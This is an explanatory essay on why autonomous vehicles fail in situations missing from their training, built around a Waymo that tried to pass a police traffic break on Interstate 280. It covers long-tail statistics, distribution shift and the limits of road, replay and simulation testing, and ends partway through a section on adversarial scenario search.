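# Why autonomous vehicles fail in situations they were not prepared for, and why they are hard to correct on the road

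## How an automated vehicle is prepared for the road

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that can drive itself on at least some roads with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the companies that sell rides in such vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts its fleet at 4,488 vehicles. A company spokesperson gives a figure of more than half a million trips a week in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

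Automated vehicles cope well with ordinary traffic. Their conspicuous failures tend to happen in unusual situations, such as a flooded street or a lane closed an hour earlier. Much of the public evidence about these failures concerns Waymo, because it runs a large fleet in the United States and anyone can read its recall filings. This doesn't mean Waymo's cars are worse than other companies'.

One odd situation arose on Friday 6 November 2026, when the California Highway Patrol (CHP) began a traffic break to clear debris from northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes and hold everyone behind them, which opens an empty stretch of road ahead. A driverless Waymo came up to the held traffic and tried to get past the patrol cars. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, which relays NBC Bay Area's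 reporting, several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and the car then stayed back with everyone else. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited the attempt when it barred Waymo from California freeways five days later.

Nobody disputes that the car tried to get round a police blockade, but accounts differ on how aggressively it did so. Brian Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, writes that the car edged toward an opening near John Daly Boulevard and hesitated, until a cruiser swerved into the gap. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes a car "blasting past" in the fast lane and then trying to get round the officer who swerved. Rivers adds that it was briefly on the shoulder.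 Some of the disagreement may come from the footage, as Richman notes in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that a copy on Reddit is labeled as sped up.

A human driver can be in the same position. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article for the electric-car site InsideEVs, Mack Hogan recalls his first traffic break, after he had moved to California. He didn't know what it was and was "plenty confused". But police cars were swerving in front of him with their lights on, and he thought it unlikely that an officer doing that wanted him to speed up, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. Hogan had no rule for traffic breaks and no practice in them, but his rough idea of what police officers are for was enough to help him respond.

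This is one man's recollection, and human drivers do not reliably obey flashing lights. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes six vehicles illegally passing a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, one January morning. One was a Waymo, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles whose drivers had presumably seen a school bus before. Hogan, however, did not know what he was looking at and still got it right. Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognises the police only when their lights are flashing. If the lights on Interstate 280 were off, the car had less to go on than Hogan did.

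### Levels of automation

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which covers most of what carmakers sell as driver assistance, the car can steer, brake and accelerate, but a person in the driving seat must watch the road the whole time and remains the driver. At Level 3 the system does the driving and the person may look away, provided that he or she takes over when the system requests it. At Level 4, as the NTSB summarises the standard, the system handles all of the driving within specific areas or conditions, and nobody has to take over. If something goes wrong, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Waymo classes its own system as Level 4. (Level 5 would be the same without the limits on where and when.)

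The difference matters a lot in strange situations. A Level 2 car that meets a traffic break already has someone like Hogan in it, while a Level 4 car has a passenger in the back or nobody. Whatever Hogan would have contributed must either be in the vehicle beforehand or come from outside, for instance through remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere provides information or advice but does not steer the car.

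An automation level specifies who must step in when the system cannot cope, not how skilled the system is or how often it needs help. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) places current systems at Levels 2 and 3 and treats the understanding of social situations as the main barrier to Level 4, yet Waymo was already carrying paying passengers at what it calls Level 4. That classification is open to argument. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, it depends on what a Waymo does while it waits for remote assistance. The vehicle belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition (the stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot go on driving). If it merely pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the right label.

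### From sensors to steering

The older way to build an automated driving system is to split the work into stages. Yu and colleagues list them as perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers call the result a modular system. It works roughly like this:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) deliver raw data.
2. Perception turns the data into a description of the scene, with a position, a speed and a type for each object. It also works out where the vehicle itself is, usually by matching the data against a stored map.
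3. Prediction gives each moving object a few likely paths over the next several seconds, with a probability for each.
4. Planning generates possible paths for the vehicle and picks one.
5. Control converts that path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

The whole cycle repeats many times a second. Most of what an onlooker would call judgement sits in the planning stage, where a common method is to add up penalties:

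*cost of a path = a × collision risk + b × rule-breaking + c × delay + d × discomfort*

The planner takes the path with the lowest total. The multipliers *a* to *d* set its priorities. If *c* is high and *b* is low, the car will cross a solid line to get around a parked van. If *b* is very high, the car may wait behind the van until it moves. Real planners have many more terms, and some hard limits that cannot be outweighed by saving time.

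Yu and colleagues find three faults in the modular design: information is lost between stages, the system relies too heavily on predefined rules, and it is brittle when a scene is ambiguous. They want to build the system around a language model, which gives them some reason to emphasise the faults of earlier designs. But the loss of information is easy to see, because a stage can pass on only what its output format has room for. If perception outputs "car, 20 mph, drifting left", the planner's input doesn't show that this is a police car deliberately holding back traffic.

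An end-to-end model replaces the hand-defined stages with a single trained network that takes in sensor data and puts out a driving path. Developers train it largely on recordings of people driving. The training program compares the network's path with the one the human driver took, then adjusts the entire network to reduce the difference. Because the network doesn't have to sort the scene into a fixed list of object types, a cue that no engineer thought to name can still affect the steering, but it will help only if the training examples taught the network to use it. A model whose training contained no traffic breaks may or may not generalize well enough from other situations to handle one sensibly.

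Developers have moved toward the learned end of this range, some further than others. Tesla announced in early 2024 that an end-to-end network had replaced most of the hand-written code for city streets in its driver-assistance software. Wayve, a British company, has worked on end-to-end driving since its early days. In December 2025, Waymo described an intermediate design, a large learned model that its engineers train as a whole but that has explicit objects and road layout between its parts, with a separate check on the path it produces. These descriptions come from the companies themselves and give little detail, and designs change between releases, so they are only a rough guide to what was on the road in late 2026.

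### What is fixed before the trip

Whichever design a developer chooses, the trained weights, hand-written rules and priorities, map, and operational design domain are in place before the car pulls out.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training example, the network produces an output, and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The network's abilities depend heavily on these examples. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Waymo gathered its freeway examples over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads. The company also made synthetic scenarios, varying the behaviour of the vehicle, the actions of others and the surrounding conditions, and worked with the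 CHP on protocols for freeway driving. If those protocols covered traffic breaks, either that information had not been built into the car on Interstate 280 or it was not in a form the car could use.

A trained network computes an output *y = f(x; θ)*, where *x* is the sensor data and *θ* is the network's weights. On the road, *x* changes constantly, but *θ* normally stays fixed until engineers have trained and tested a new version and released it to the fleet. The car keeps a short-term record of its surroundings so that it can continue tracking a cyclist who disappears behind a van, but this record does not change the weights. Cars on the same release share the same weights, so they all have the same gaps in what they have learned.

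A release can cover a lot of cars at once. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its vehicles, having stopped for a school bus, sometimes set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The NTSB gives the number of vehicles as 3,067. By the time of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), every one of them had the corrected software. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator that receives such filings.)

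In the same filing, Waymo states that it built the system with features that keep it from impeding priority vehicles. Such a priority is sensible in general but can give the wrong result on a particular street, because whoever sets it has to rank one danger against another before knowing the scene. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a later defect, in which Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the zone, or to both. This wording does not show whether engineers wrote the faulty priority by hand or the system acquired it in training, and in a modern system the two can be hard to separate.

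Level 4 vehicles also rely on high-definition maps made in advance. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) explains that when a road changes suddenly, the map no longer matches what the sensors detect. The usual cause is construction, where the sensors can at least pick up cones and barriers. During a traffic break, however, the lanes stay where they were and only the permission to use them changes, so a map can be accurate to the centimetre and still not show the change.

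The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer says the system may drive. In California, the DMV must approve it. According to a Waymo letter to the state's Public Utilities Commission, the DMV approved an expansion of the company's domain on 21 November 2025 into further parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo had separately allowed freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. One of these was the San Francisco Bay Area, so the car on Interstate 280 was inside its domain when it met the patrol cars. A domain can specify types of road and weather, but it cannot list everything that might happen there, so permitting freeways also means permitting traffic breaks, whether or not anyone considered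 them.

A developer can change the map and the domain fairly quickly. In a letter about another recall, NHTSA says that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on all affected vehicles by 20 April 2026, while the final remedy was still being developed. A quick narrowing like this is a scope restriction. It keeps the car away from the difficult situation but does not change how the car would handle it.

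The domain included Interstate 280, and the map was presumably right about the lanes, which suggests that the fault lay in the networks' weights or the planner's priorities. Perhaps the networks had been trained on too few traffic breaks to represent one as anything but slow cars with a gap between them. Or perhaps they classified the police vehicles correctly and the planner still favoured the gap. The news reports and the video do not show which explanation is right. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted by WFTV, says that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the roadway but that "many times, it can't understand context", which fits either explanation.

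Hogan's preparation was also incomplete, but he filled the gap himself, on the spot, with what he knew about the police. When a driverless car's preparation is incomplete, the questions are which part was missing and who or what can supply it in time. The candidates are the system in the vehicle, a remote operator, and engineers, whose next release may be weeks away.

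## Why some situations are missing from the preparation

Engineers cannot show a car every scene it will ever meet, so they train it on a sample and rely on the rest being similar. Suppose that *x* is what the sensors deliver at some moment and *y* is the right response to it. The training examples follow a probability distribution *P(x, y)*, and the situations that the car meets in service follow another, *Q(x, y)*. Distribution shift means that the two differ:

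*P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y)*

Driving conditions can differ from the training data in two ways, because *P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)*, where *x* is the scene and *y* is the right response. Scenes may appear with different frequencies, for example when a car trained only on data from sunny days drives in the rain. The right response to the same scene may also differ. When a light turns green in Pittsburgh, drivers going straight often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them, a custom locals call the Pittsburgh left. In most American cities the turning car waits, so a network trained in those cities has learned the wrong response for a Pittsburgh intersection that looks ordinary.

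Shift is harmful because training makes the error small only on average over *P*, so a scene with almost no probability under *P* has almost no influence on what the network learns. How the network handles such a scene depends on what it learned from others. It may handle the scene well, since new scenes often resemble old ones, but training does not guarantee this.

People in the industry call such a scene an edge case. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, applies the term to anything that the training data lack or contain too little of, even if it is common in the world. For example, his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction, where people often wear such clothing.

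Koopman also writes that any mistake by an automated vehicle whose equipment is working properly is an edge case by definition. This seems too strong. A planner that puts too much weight on avoiding delay can choose badly in a scene that the training covered well, and more examples of that scene would not necessarily fix the problem.

### Objects, conditions, combinations and bad luck

Sometimes the preparation leaves out a type of object. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He thinks, though, that general-purpose vision software handles such oddities fairly well. It helps that a car can steer around a solid object without identifying it.

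A condition can also be missing from the training data. Koopman imagines a system with one cluster of training data from dry roads and another from wet roads. A damp road, after the rain has stopped and the puddles have gone, lies between the two clusters. The system may treat it, more or less arbitrarily, as fully dry or fully wet, when the right behaviour is probably somewhere in between. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both clusters, so the training data give no basis for any response.

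New combinations of familiar things are harder to spot. Koopman compares two scenes, each with a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian is resting a hand on an ordinary signpost. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs. The main difference between the scenes is whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and the clues that might help (a high-visibility vest, roadworks in view, a sign on the map) can each be absent or misleading.

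The number of possible scenes also grows very quickly with the number of facts needed to describe them. Twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether someone is standing in the road, allow more than a million possible scenes. Driving involves far more than twenty such facts, and many of them are matters of degree. This is a version of what mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give it as one of two reasons for the industry's slow progress.

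Finally, an event may be part of ordinary driving but never appear in the sample. For example, a dry road is occasionally slippery because someone has spilled oil or sand on it. Koopman compares this to studying a million Powerball lottery tickets to learn the odds. Each ticket has a 1 in 292,201,338 chance of winning the grand prize, so it is about 99.7% likely that the sample contains no grand prize. *P* and *Q* can be identical here, and the event is missing because the sample is too small.

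The traffic break on Interstate 280 might be a new combination of patrol cars, slow traffic and an empty stretch of road, which are all familiar separately. Or it might be a normal part of Californian driving that happened to be missing from the training data. Engineers would need to look at the data to know. If the gap is due to chance, they would need to collect more driving of the same sort, but if the data lacks a condition or road type, they would need to drive somewhere else.

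### Glare, fog and dust

Even common conditions can cause trouble. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency had identified nine incidents by the time it upgraded the investigation in March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The investigation now involves more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

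FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

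NHTSA was still investigating in July 2026, when it asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), so none of this is a finding of a defect. The letter describes glare, fog and dust as "relatively common" and says the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities.

Tesla very likely had recordings of low sun, but there may have been too few in the training set. Alternatively, the glare may have completely hidden the vehicle ahead from the camera. Training on more such images could not have solved that problem, and the system would have needed a reliable check on whether its input was good enough to drive on. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying glare crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported as a result. The same limitations would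 make it harder for Tesla to train on those crashes.

### The arithmetic of the long tail

Glare is a known problem, so someone can be assigned to work on it, but many other situations are on nobody's list. They belong to the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. How much driving it takes to deal with them depends on how the surprises are spread out, as two imaginary worlds show.

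In world A there are 100 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once per 100,000 miles on average. In world B there are 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each of them once per 100 million miles. The overall rate is the same:

- World A: 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.001 surprises per mile
- World B: 100,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.001 surprises per mile

In both worlds, there is one surprise every 1,000 miles. Suppose engineers fix each kind of surprise completely and immediately the first time a car meets it. If a kind occurs once every *m* miles on average, the probability that it has not yet appeared after *M* miles is about *e^(−M/m)*. This is also the share of the original surprise rate that should remain. After a million miles, *M/m* is 10 in world A and 0.01 in world B.

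| Miles driven | Surprise rate left in A | Surprise rate left in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 10 million | practically none | 90% |
| 100 million | practically none | 37% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 0.005% |

After a million miles, the cars in world A meet almost no surprises. The engineers in world B have by then fixed about 995 kinds of surprise, roughly ten times as many as ever existed in A, but their cars still meet a surprise every 1,010 miles, barely less often than at the start.

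The example is adapted from Koopman (2018), with every mileage divided by a thousand. In Koopman's heavy-tailed case, a billion miles of testing reveal only 1% of the surprises, and fixing these raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Earlier that year, he had written in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the tail of surprises is heavy enough, a developer who test-drives the vehicle and fixes each failure as it appears may hit a ceiling before the vehicle is acceptably safe.

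Nobody has shown that real roads are like world B, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide that suggests it. Developers could test the idea by counting how often each kind of surprise recurs and publishing the results. If engineers fixed nothing for a million miles, they would record about 1,000 surprises in either world, but each kind would appear about ten times in world A, while almost every surprise in world B would be the first of its kind. It would be hard to decide which surprises count as the same kind.

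Real fleets have driven much further than a million miles. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, claims to have driven more than 350 million kilometres (about 217 million miles), according to am730's *蘿蔔快跑於8月與港鐵及機管局測試 複雜路段仍穩定運行*. In world B, that much driving would leave 11% of the surprise rate. If each kind of surprise occurred only once per 100 billion miles, as in Koopman's original example, 99.8% would be left. The same mileage could therefore eliminate most of the surprise rate or almost none of it, depending on how rare each kind is. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that someone notices every surprise and that every repair works.

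### Little signal from rare events

Seeing a rare event once may not be enough, because a learning algorithm gets very little out of it. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. The training program usually adjusts the weights for a batch of *n* examples at a time. If *X₁* to *Xₙ* are the adjustments that would suit the individual examples, it moves the weights in the direction of their average:

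*average change = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) ÷ n*

Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal and critical ones. In their model, all of the useful signal about safety comes from the critical examples, and normal driving contributes nothing on average. Each normal example still shifts the network's weights slightly, which adds noise that cancels out only over a very large number of examples.

If one example in a million is critical and a batch contains 1,000 examples, about 999 in every 1,000 batches have no critical example. In those batches, the weights change without any information about the rare event. When a batch does contain a critical example, that example makes up only a thousandth of the average, and variation among the other 999 can easily hide its effect.

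Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction *ρ* of the examples is critical, the variance of the average over all the examples is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be if the program counted only the critical ones. With *ρ* at one in a million, the program needs at least a million times as many examples to reach the same precision. The proof assumes that critical examples change the weights no more than normal ones do. This is plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random. Later, the network probably makes larger errors on rare scenes than on common ones, so the actual increase in variance may be smaller.

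Engineers could train mostly on the critical examples, but they would first have to find them. The algorithm needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash as well as crashes, because it has to learn what success looks like, and even the recording of a crash may contain nothing useful in its early part. American drivers crash roughly twice per million miles, by Liu and Feng's figures, and have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet is helpful. Tech Brew reports that the company has built a machine-learning system to search for that data. Such a search should find more construction workers with hand-held signs once engineers have thought of them, but it is less clear how it would find a situation that nobody has thought of.

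### What a written domain leaves out

An operational design domain can keep a car away from conditions that someone can check in advance, such as snow, but not from a police officer who improvises with a patrol car. Writing "no police activity" into the domain would help only if the car could recognise police activity, and that ability is in doubt.

In an ordinary car, the driver makes up for this without written instructions. Koopman (2024) lists some of the jobs left undone when there is no driver: handling surprises, keeping the car within its operating limits, and interpreting the rules to do the right thing. The operational design domain sets out the operating limits in writing, but it has no obvious place for the other jobs.

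Local customs are also missing from the preparation. In his essay on edge cases, Koopman mentions chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces on the street, and families who walk to worship on Friday evenings. Other examples are Halloween and university students who run from the bus across a busy road when a class is about to start. All of these can happen on roads, at speeds and in weather that the domain permits. A person who has lived in the neighbourhood for a year expects them, and a visitor who doesn't will at least slow down.

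Some events could not have been in anyone's data because the robotaxis caused them. Gioino (2026), in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, an article for Fortune's Chinese edition, reports that protesters in downtown Los Angeles smashed and burned at least six Waymos in June 2025. They believed the cars' cameras were supplying footage to the police. Waymo suspended its downtown service then and again during several later protests, restricting its scope in response to a hazard that a list of roads and weather would not have included.

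A new city or type of road brings new cases. On freeways, Waymo's cars encountered construction zones at high speed, and then the traffic break. Baidu has expanded its tests in Hong Kong in stages. It already ran Apollo Go in more than ten mainland cities when it began testing on the airport island, under a licence of November 2024. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑測試一年達24萬公里零意外 運輸署未定無人車商業化時間* describes how the tests then spread to Tung Chung, the south of Hong Kong Island and the crowded streets of eastern Kowloon, where the system could learn to handle roundabouts and heavy traffic. Each car had a backup operator. Baidu reported no accidents in 240,000 kilometres up to the end of May 2026. According to am730, it started testing without a driver only in late July, back on the airport island. This caution suggests that the company did not expect its mainland experience to carry over automatically.

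Familiar territory can also change. On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit three metres deep in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing in south-western China. The passenger was unhurt. Apollo Go had operated in Yongchuan since June 2022 and had every chance to know the district, but the pit was new. Witnesses quoted in The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the pit, but it was unclear whether the car hit a barrier on its way in.

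The published account is consistent with the car driving through a barricade or through a gap in one, and how to classify the case depends on which happened. If the car drove through a barricade, its perception or planning failed on objects that any city-driving system should have encountered before. If it drove through a gap, the scene was more unusual, with a hole in a road that the car's map may still have shown as open.

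### More data or broader knowledge

Developers can reply that a growing fleet will close these gaps in time, since each additional car records more unusual scenes and engineers can simulate variations that no car has met. In a place like world A, this would be right. Even in world B, a billion miles would be enough to close the gaps if conditions did not change in the meantime and every repair worked.

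Olson thinks the plan fails in practice. He compares it to Pokémon, with developers trying to collect every edge case so that none is new to the car. The tail of rare situations is so long, he told Tech Brew, that a car keeps meeting new ones anyway. Koopman thinks developers only need to prepare for enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but he believes this is easily a decade away, if it is possible. His estimate is a judgement, because calculating it would require knowing the shape of the tail.

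The more interesting reply is that a car with broad general knowledge would not need to see each kind of surprise separately. Olson gives the example of a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons and has seen very little, but copes with unfamiliar situations by reasoning about them. Suppose that the 100,000 kinds of surprise in world B fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that a system which has learned to handle one member of a family can handle the rest. The car then meets each family once per 100,000 miles, which makes world B equivalent to world A, so a million miles of driving are enough.

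Much therefore depends on how widely a model can apply what it learns. Large models trained on text and images contain knowledge that driving data lack. For example, Yu and colleagues note that such a model can infer from a ball rolling into the street that a child may follow. In *HERMES*, Tang, You and colleagues (2026) found that written guidance from a large model improved the paths that a smaller driving model planned in rare scenes, although they prepared the guidance in advance, not while a car was moving. They also cite research in which strong general models did poorly in construction zones until engineers adapted them to such zones. If a model needs this separate training, its general knowledge does not yet enable it to handle varied construction zones as one kind of situation. Speed is also an obstacle, because large models deliberate slowly while a car must be controlled within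 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues regard this conflict as unresolved.

In February 2026, Gioino reports, a Waymo in Atlanta drove through a police cordon and a scene where officers were working. Nine months later, a Waymo tried to pass the line of patrol cars on Interstate 280. A human driver would understand that in both cases the police had closed a piece of road and that one should stay out of it. Either nobody had used the first incident to correct the fleet, or the correction did not extend from a cordon to a row of moving cars.

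## Why testing does not reveal what is missing

Developers test their software before release, and testing finds many gaps in the preparation. But a test can reveal a gap only if it includes the situation and the engineers count the wrong response as a failure. Developers can drive on public roads, stage events on a closed course, replay recorded drives, work through a catalogue of scenarios, or simulate traffic on a computer, but all five methods can miss a traffic break.

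### Miles on public roads

Road testing is the most realistic method because the traffic is real. The car drives on public roads, usually with a safety driver at first, and engineers count crashes, interventions and other bad events per mile. But the worst events are rare, so a dangerous car can drive a long way without one.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a car would have to go. Suppose it has a probability *R* of failing in any one mile. The chance that it completes *n* miles without failing is *(1 − R)ⁿ*, which for a small *R* is very nearly *e^(−Rn)*. The tester wants a test so long that a car with an unacceptable *R* would probably fail somewhere along the way. If *C* is the required confidence, such a car should have a chance of only 1 − *C* of getting through:

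*e^(−Rn) = 1 − C*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the length of the test:

*n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R*

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *R* per mile, a car must drive −ln(0.05) ÷ *R* miles, or about 3 ÷ *R*, without a failure. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For that rate, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

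The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. A safer car would have to drive even farther because deaths would be less frequent.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 4 million miles, which a large fleet can drive in a week or two. Fleets can also now drive distances that seemed unrealistic in 2016. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the figure in the RAND report. But those miles span many software releases, and the formula assumes that *R* stays the same.

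### Three hundred traffic breaks

The same formula works if *n* counts encounters with one situation and *R* is the probability of mishandling each one. A car must get through about 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 traffic breaks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1% of them. At an assumed rate of one every 100,000 freeway miles, that takes 30 million freeway miles. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 474 encounters, or 47 million miles.

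This estimate is probably optimistic, because many encounters barely test the car. In a traffic break, most drivers are stuck behind other vehicles and could not pass the patrol cars. A driverless car in the middle of the queue will behave correctly whether or not it recognizes the break. If the car is near enough to the front to pass in only one encounter in ten, the distance needed rises from 30 million miles to 300 million. The encounters also have to resemble future ones. Three hundred breaks on a straight, dry freeway with the patrol cars' lights flashing would be a poor guide to one on a wet bend with the lights off.

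The same 30 million miles would also test every other equally common situation. But the rarer surprises in the long-tail calculation each occur once per 100 million miles, so 300 encounters with any one of them would take 30 billion miles.

Waymo currently can't collect this evidence on California's freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the company may not operate or test there until it shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states, so much of the evidence for lifting the ban may have to come from somewhere other than public freeways.

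### Why a new release weakens old evidence

Suppose a fleet does complete 300 clean traffic breaks, and engineers then release new software. Those 300 encounters measured the old version's failure rate. The new version may be better, but it may also contain a regression, meaning that it gets something wrong that the old version got right. Strictly, engineers therefore have to restart the count from zero.

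A fleet that covers a million freeway miles a week would need 30 weeks for the test, and its developer might well want to change the software several times in that time. Delaying repairs would leave known faults in the cars, but each repair would make the miles already driven less relevant. For example, a repair to how the cars handle traffic breaks would invalidate some of the evidence already collected about traffic breaks.

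After changing the system, engineers can still use some of the evidence from earlier tests. If they have only corrected a speed limit on the map, the car's response to patrol cars is very unlikely to have changed. A retrained network is harder to judge because the same weights contribute to many responses, so an adjustment for construction zones could alter how the car treats slow traffic near the police. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine every scene in which the two versions choose different paths. This comparison covers only the recorded scenes, so for rarer situations someone still has to decide how much weight to give the miles driven before the change.

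### Closed courses and replayed drives

Engineers can stage rare events on a closed course instead of waiting for them. To stage a traffic break, trained drivers weave the engineers' own cars, with lights flashing, across the lanes in front of the automated vehicle. The engineers measure when the vehicle detects the cars, how it brakes, how much room it leaves, and whether it does the same on the next run. A team could stage 300 traffic breaks in a few weeks. Waymo spent a day collecting data with school buses in Austin for a related purpose.

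Repeating one staged traffic break 300 times, though, shows only that the car copes with that staging, on that track, with drivers who know the plan. The repeats are not independent samples of what the highway patrol does. Engineers can vary the lighting, the number of patrol cars and the surrounding traffic, but they have to think of each variation, and of testing traffic breaks in the first place.

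In replay testing, engineers feed sensor data recorded on real drives into new software. They examine what the software detects and what path it chooses, often comparing that path with a human driver's, but no car drives the chosen path. Engineers can cover a huge number of miles this way, and the data contain real glare and dirt.

But the other vehicles in a recording cannot react to what the new software does. In the recording from Interstate 280, a patrol car swerves because the Waymo is heading for the gap. If engineers replayed the scene with software that stayed back, the patrol car would still swerve, even though the Waymo was no longer heading for the gap. If the software drove more aggressively, the patrol car would swerve too late or in the wrong place. The first second or two of such a replay can be informative, but the longer the new path differs from the old one, the less realistic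 the replay becomes.

### Scenario catalogues and simulators

A scenario catalogue is a list of scenes with adjustable details. One entry might be a car cutting in from the left, with settings for its speed, the gap between the vehicles and the state of the road. Engineers run the scene with many combinations of settings and record whether the automated vehicle hits anything, how close it comes and how hard it brakes. Ten settings with ten values each make ten billion combinations, so engineers usually test only a sample. Even passing every combination would not show how the vehicle would handle a scene that is not on the list.

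Most of these runs take place in a simulator, where the surrounding traffic can react and a crash does no damage. The results are only as accurate as the simulation, which can misrepresent real driving in several ways.

Many simulators don't simulate sensors. They give the planner a list of objects with exact positions, which is a fair test of planning but doesn't test perception. Others generate camera images and lidar returns, so their results depend on how realistic these are. If the simulator does not reproduce low sun on a dirty lens, the car will pass a test that it would fail on the road, as Tesla's cars have failed in glare. The car can also fail in simulation because of an oddity in the generated image that no real camera would produce.

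Simulated people tend to be too orderly. A common way to simulate drivers is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how quickly that gap is closing. It produces believable queues, but a car that follows it will never weave across four lanes to hold everyone back or swerve to stop someone from getting past. To simulate that behaviour, an engineer would first have to know about it and then program it separately.

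A simulator, like a road test, can spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Liu and Feng describe a remedy called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once per 100,000 miles on real roads. The simulator produces one every 100 miles, and engineers count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash, which gives the right average from far fewer simulated miles. This works well in simple scenes, but the random error in the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Liu and Feng say this is why most such methods are limited to simple scenarios. To weight the crashes correctly, engineers also need to know how often the event happens on real roads, and they have no such figure for an event they have not considered.

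### Programs that search for failures

Engineers can try to find difficult scenes they would not have imagined by having a program search for them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents one such method, ADV-0, from researchers in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Montreal. It pits two learned programs against each other in simulated scenes that start from recorded traffic. The defender drives the car. It gains points for completing its route and keeping up its speed, and loses many points for colliding or leaving the road. The attacker controls other traffic and tries to minimize the defender's total score.

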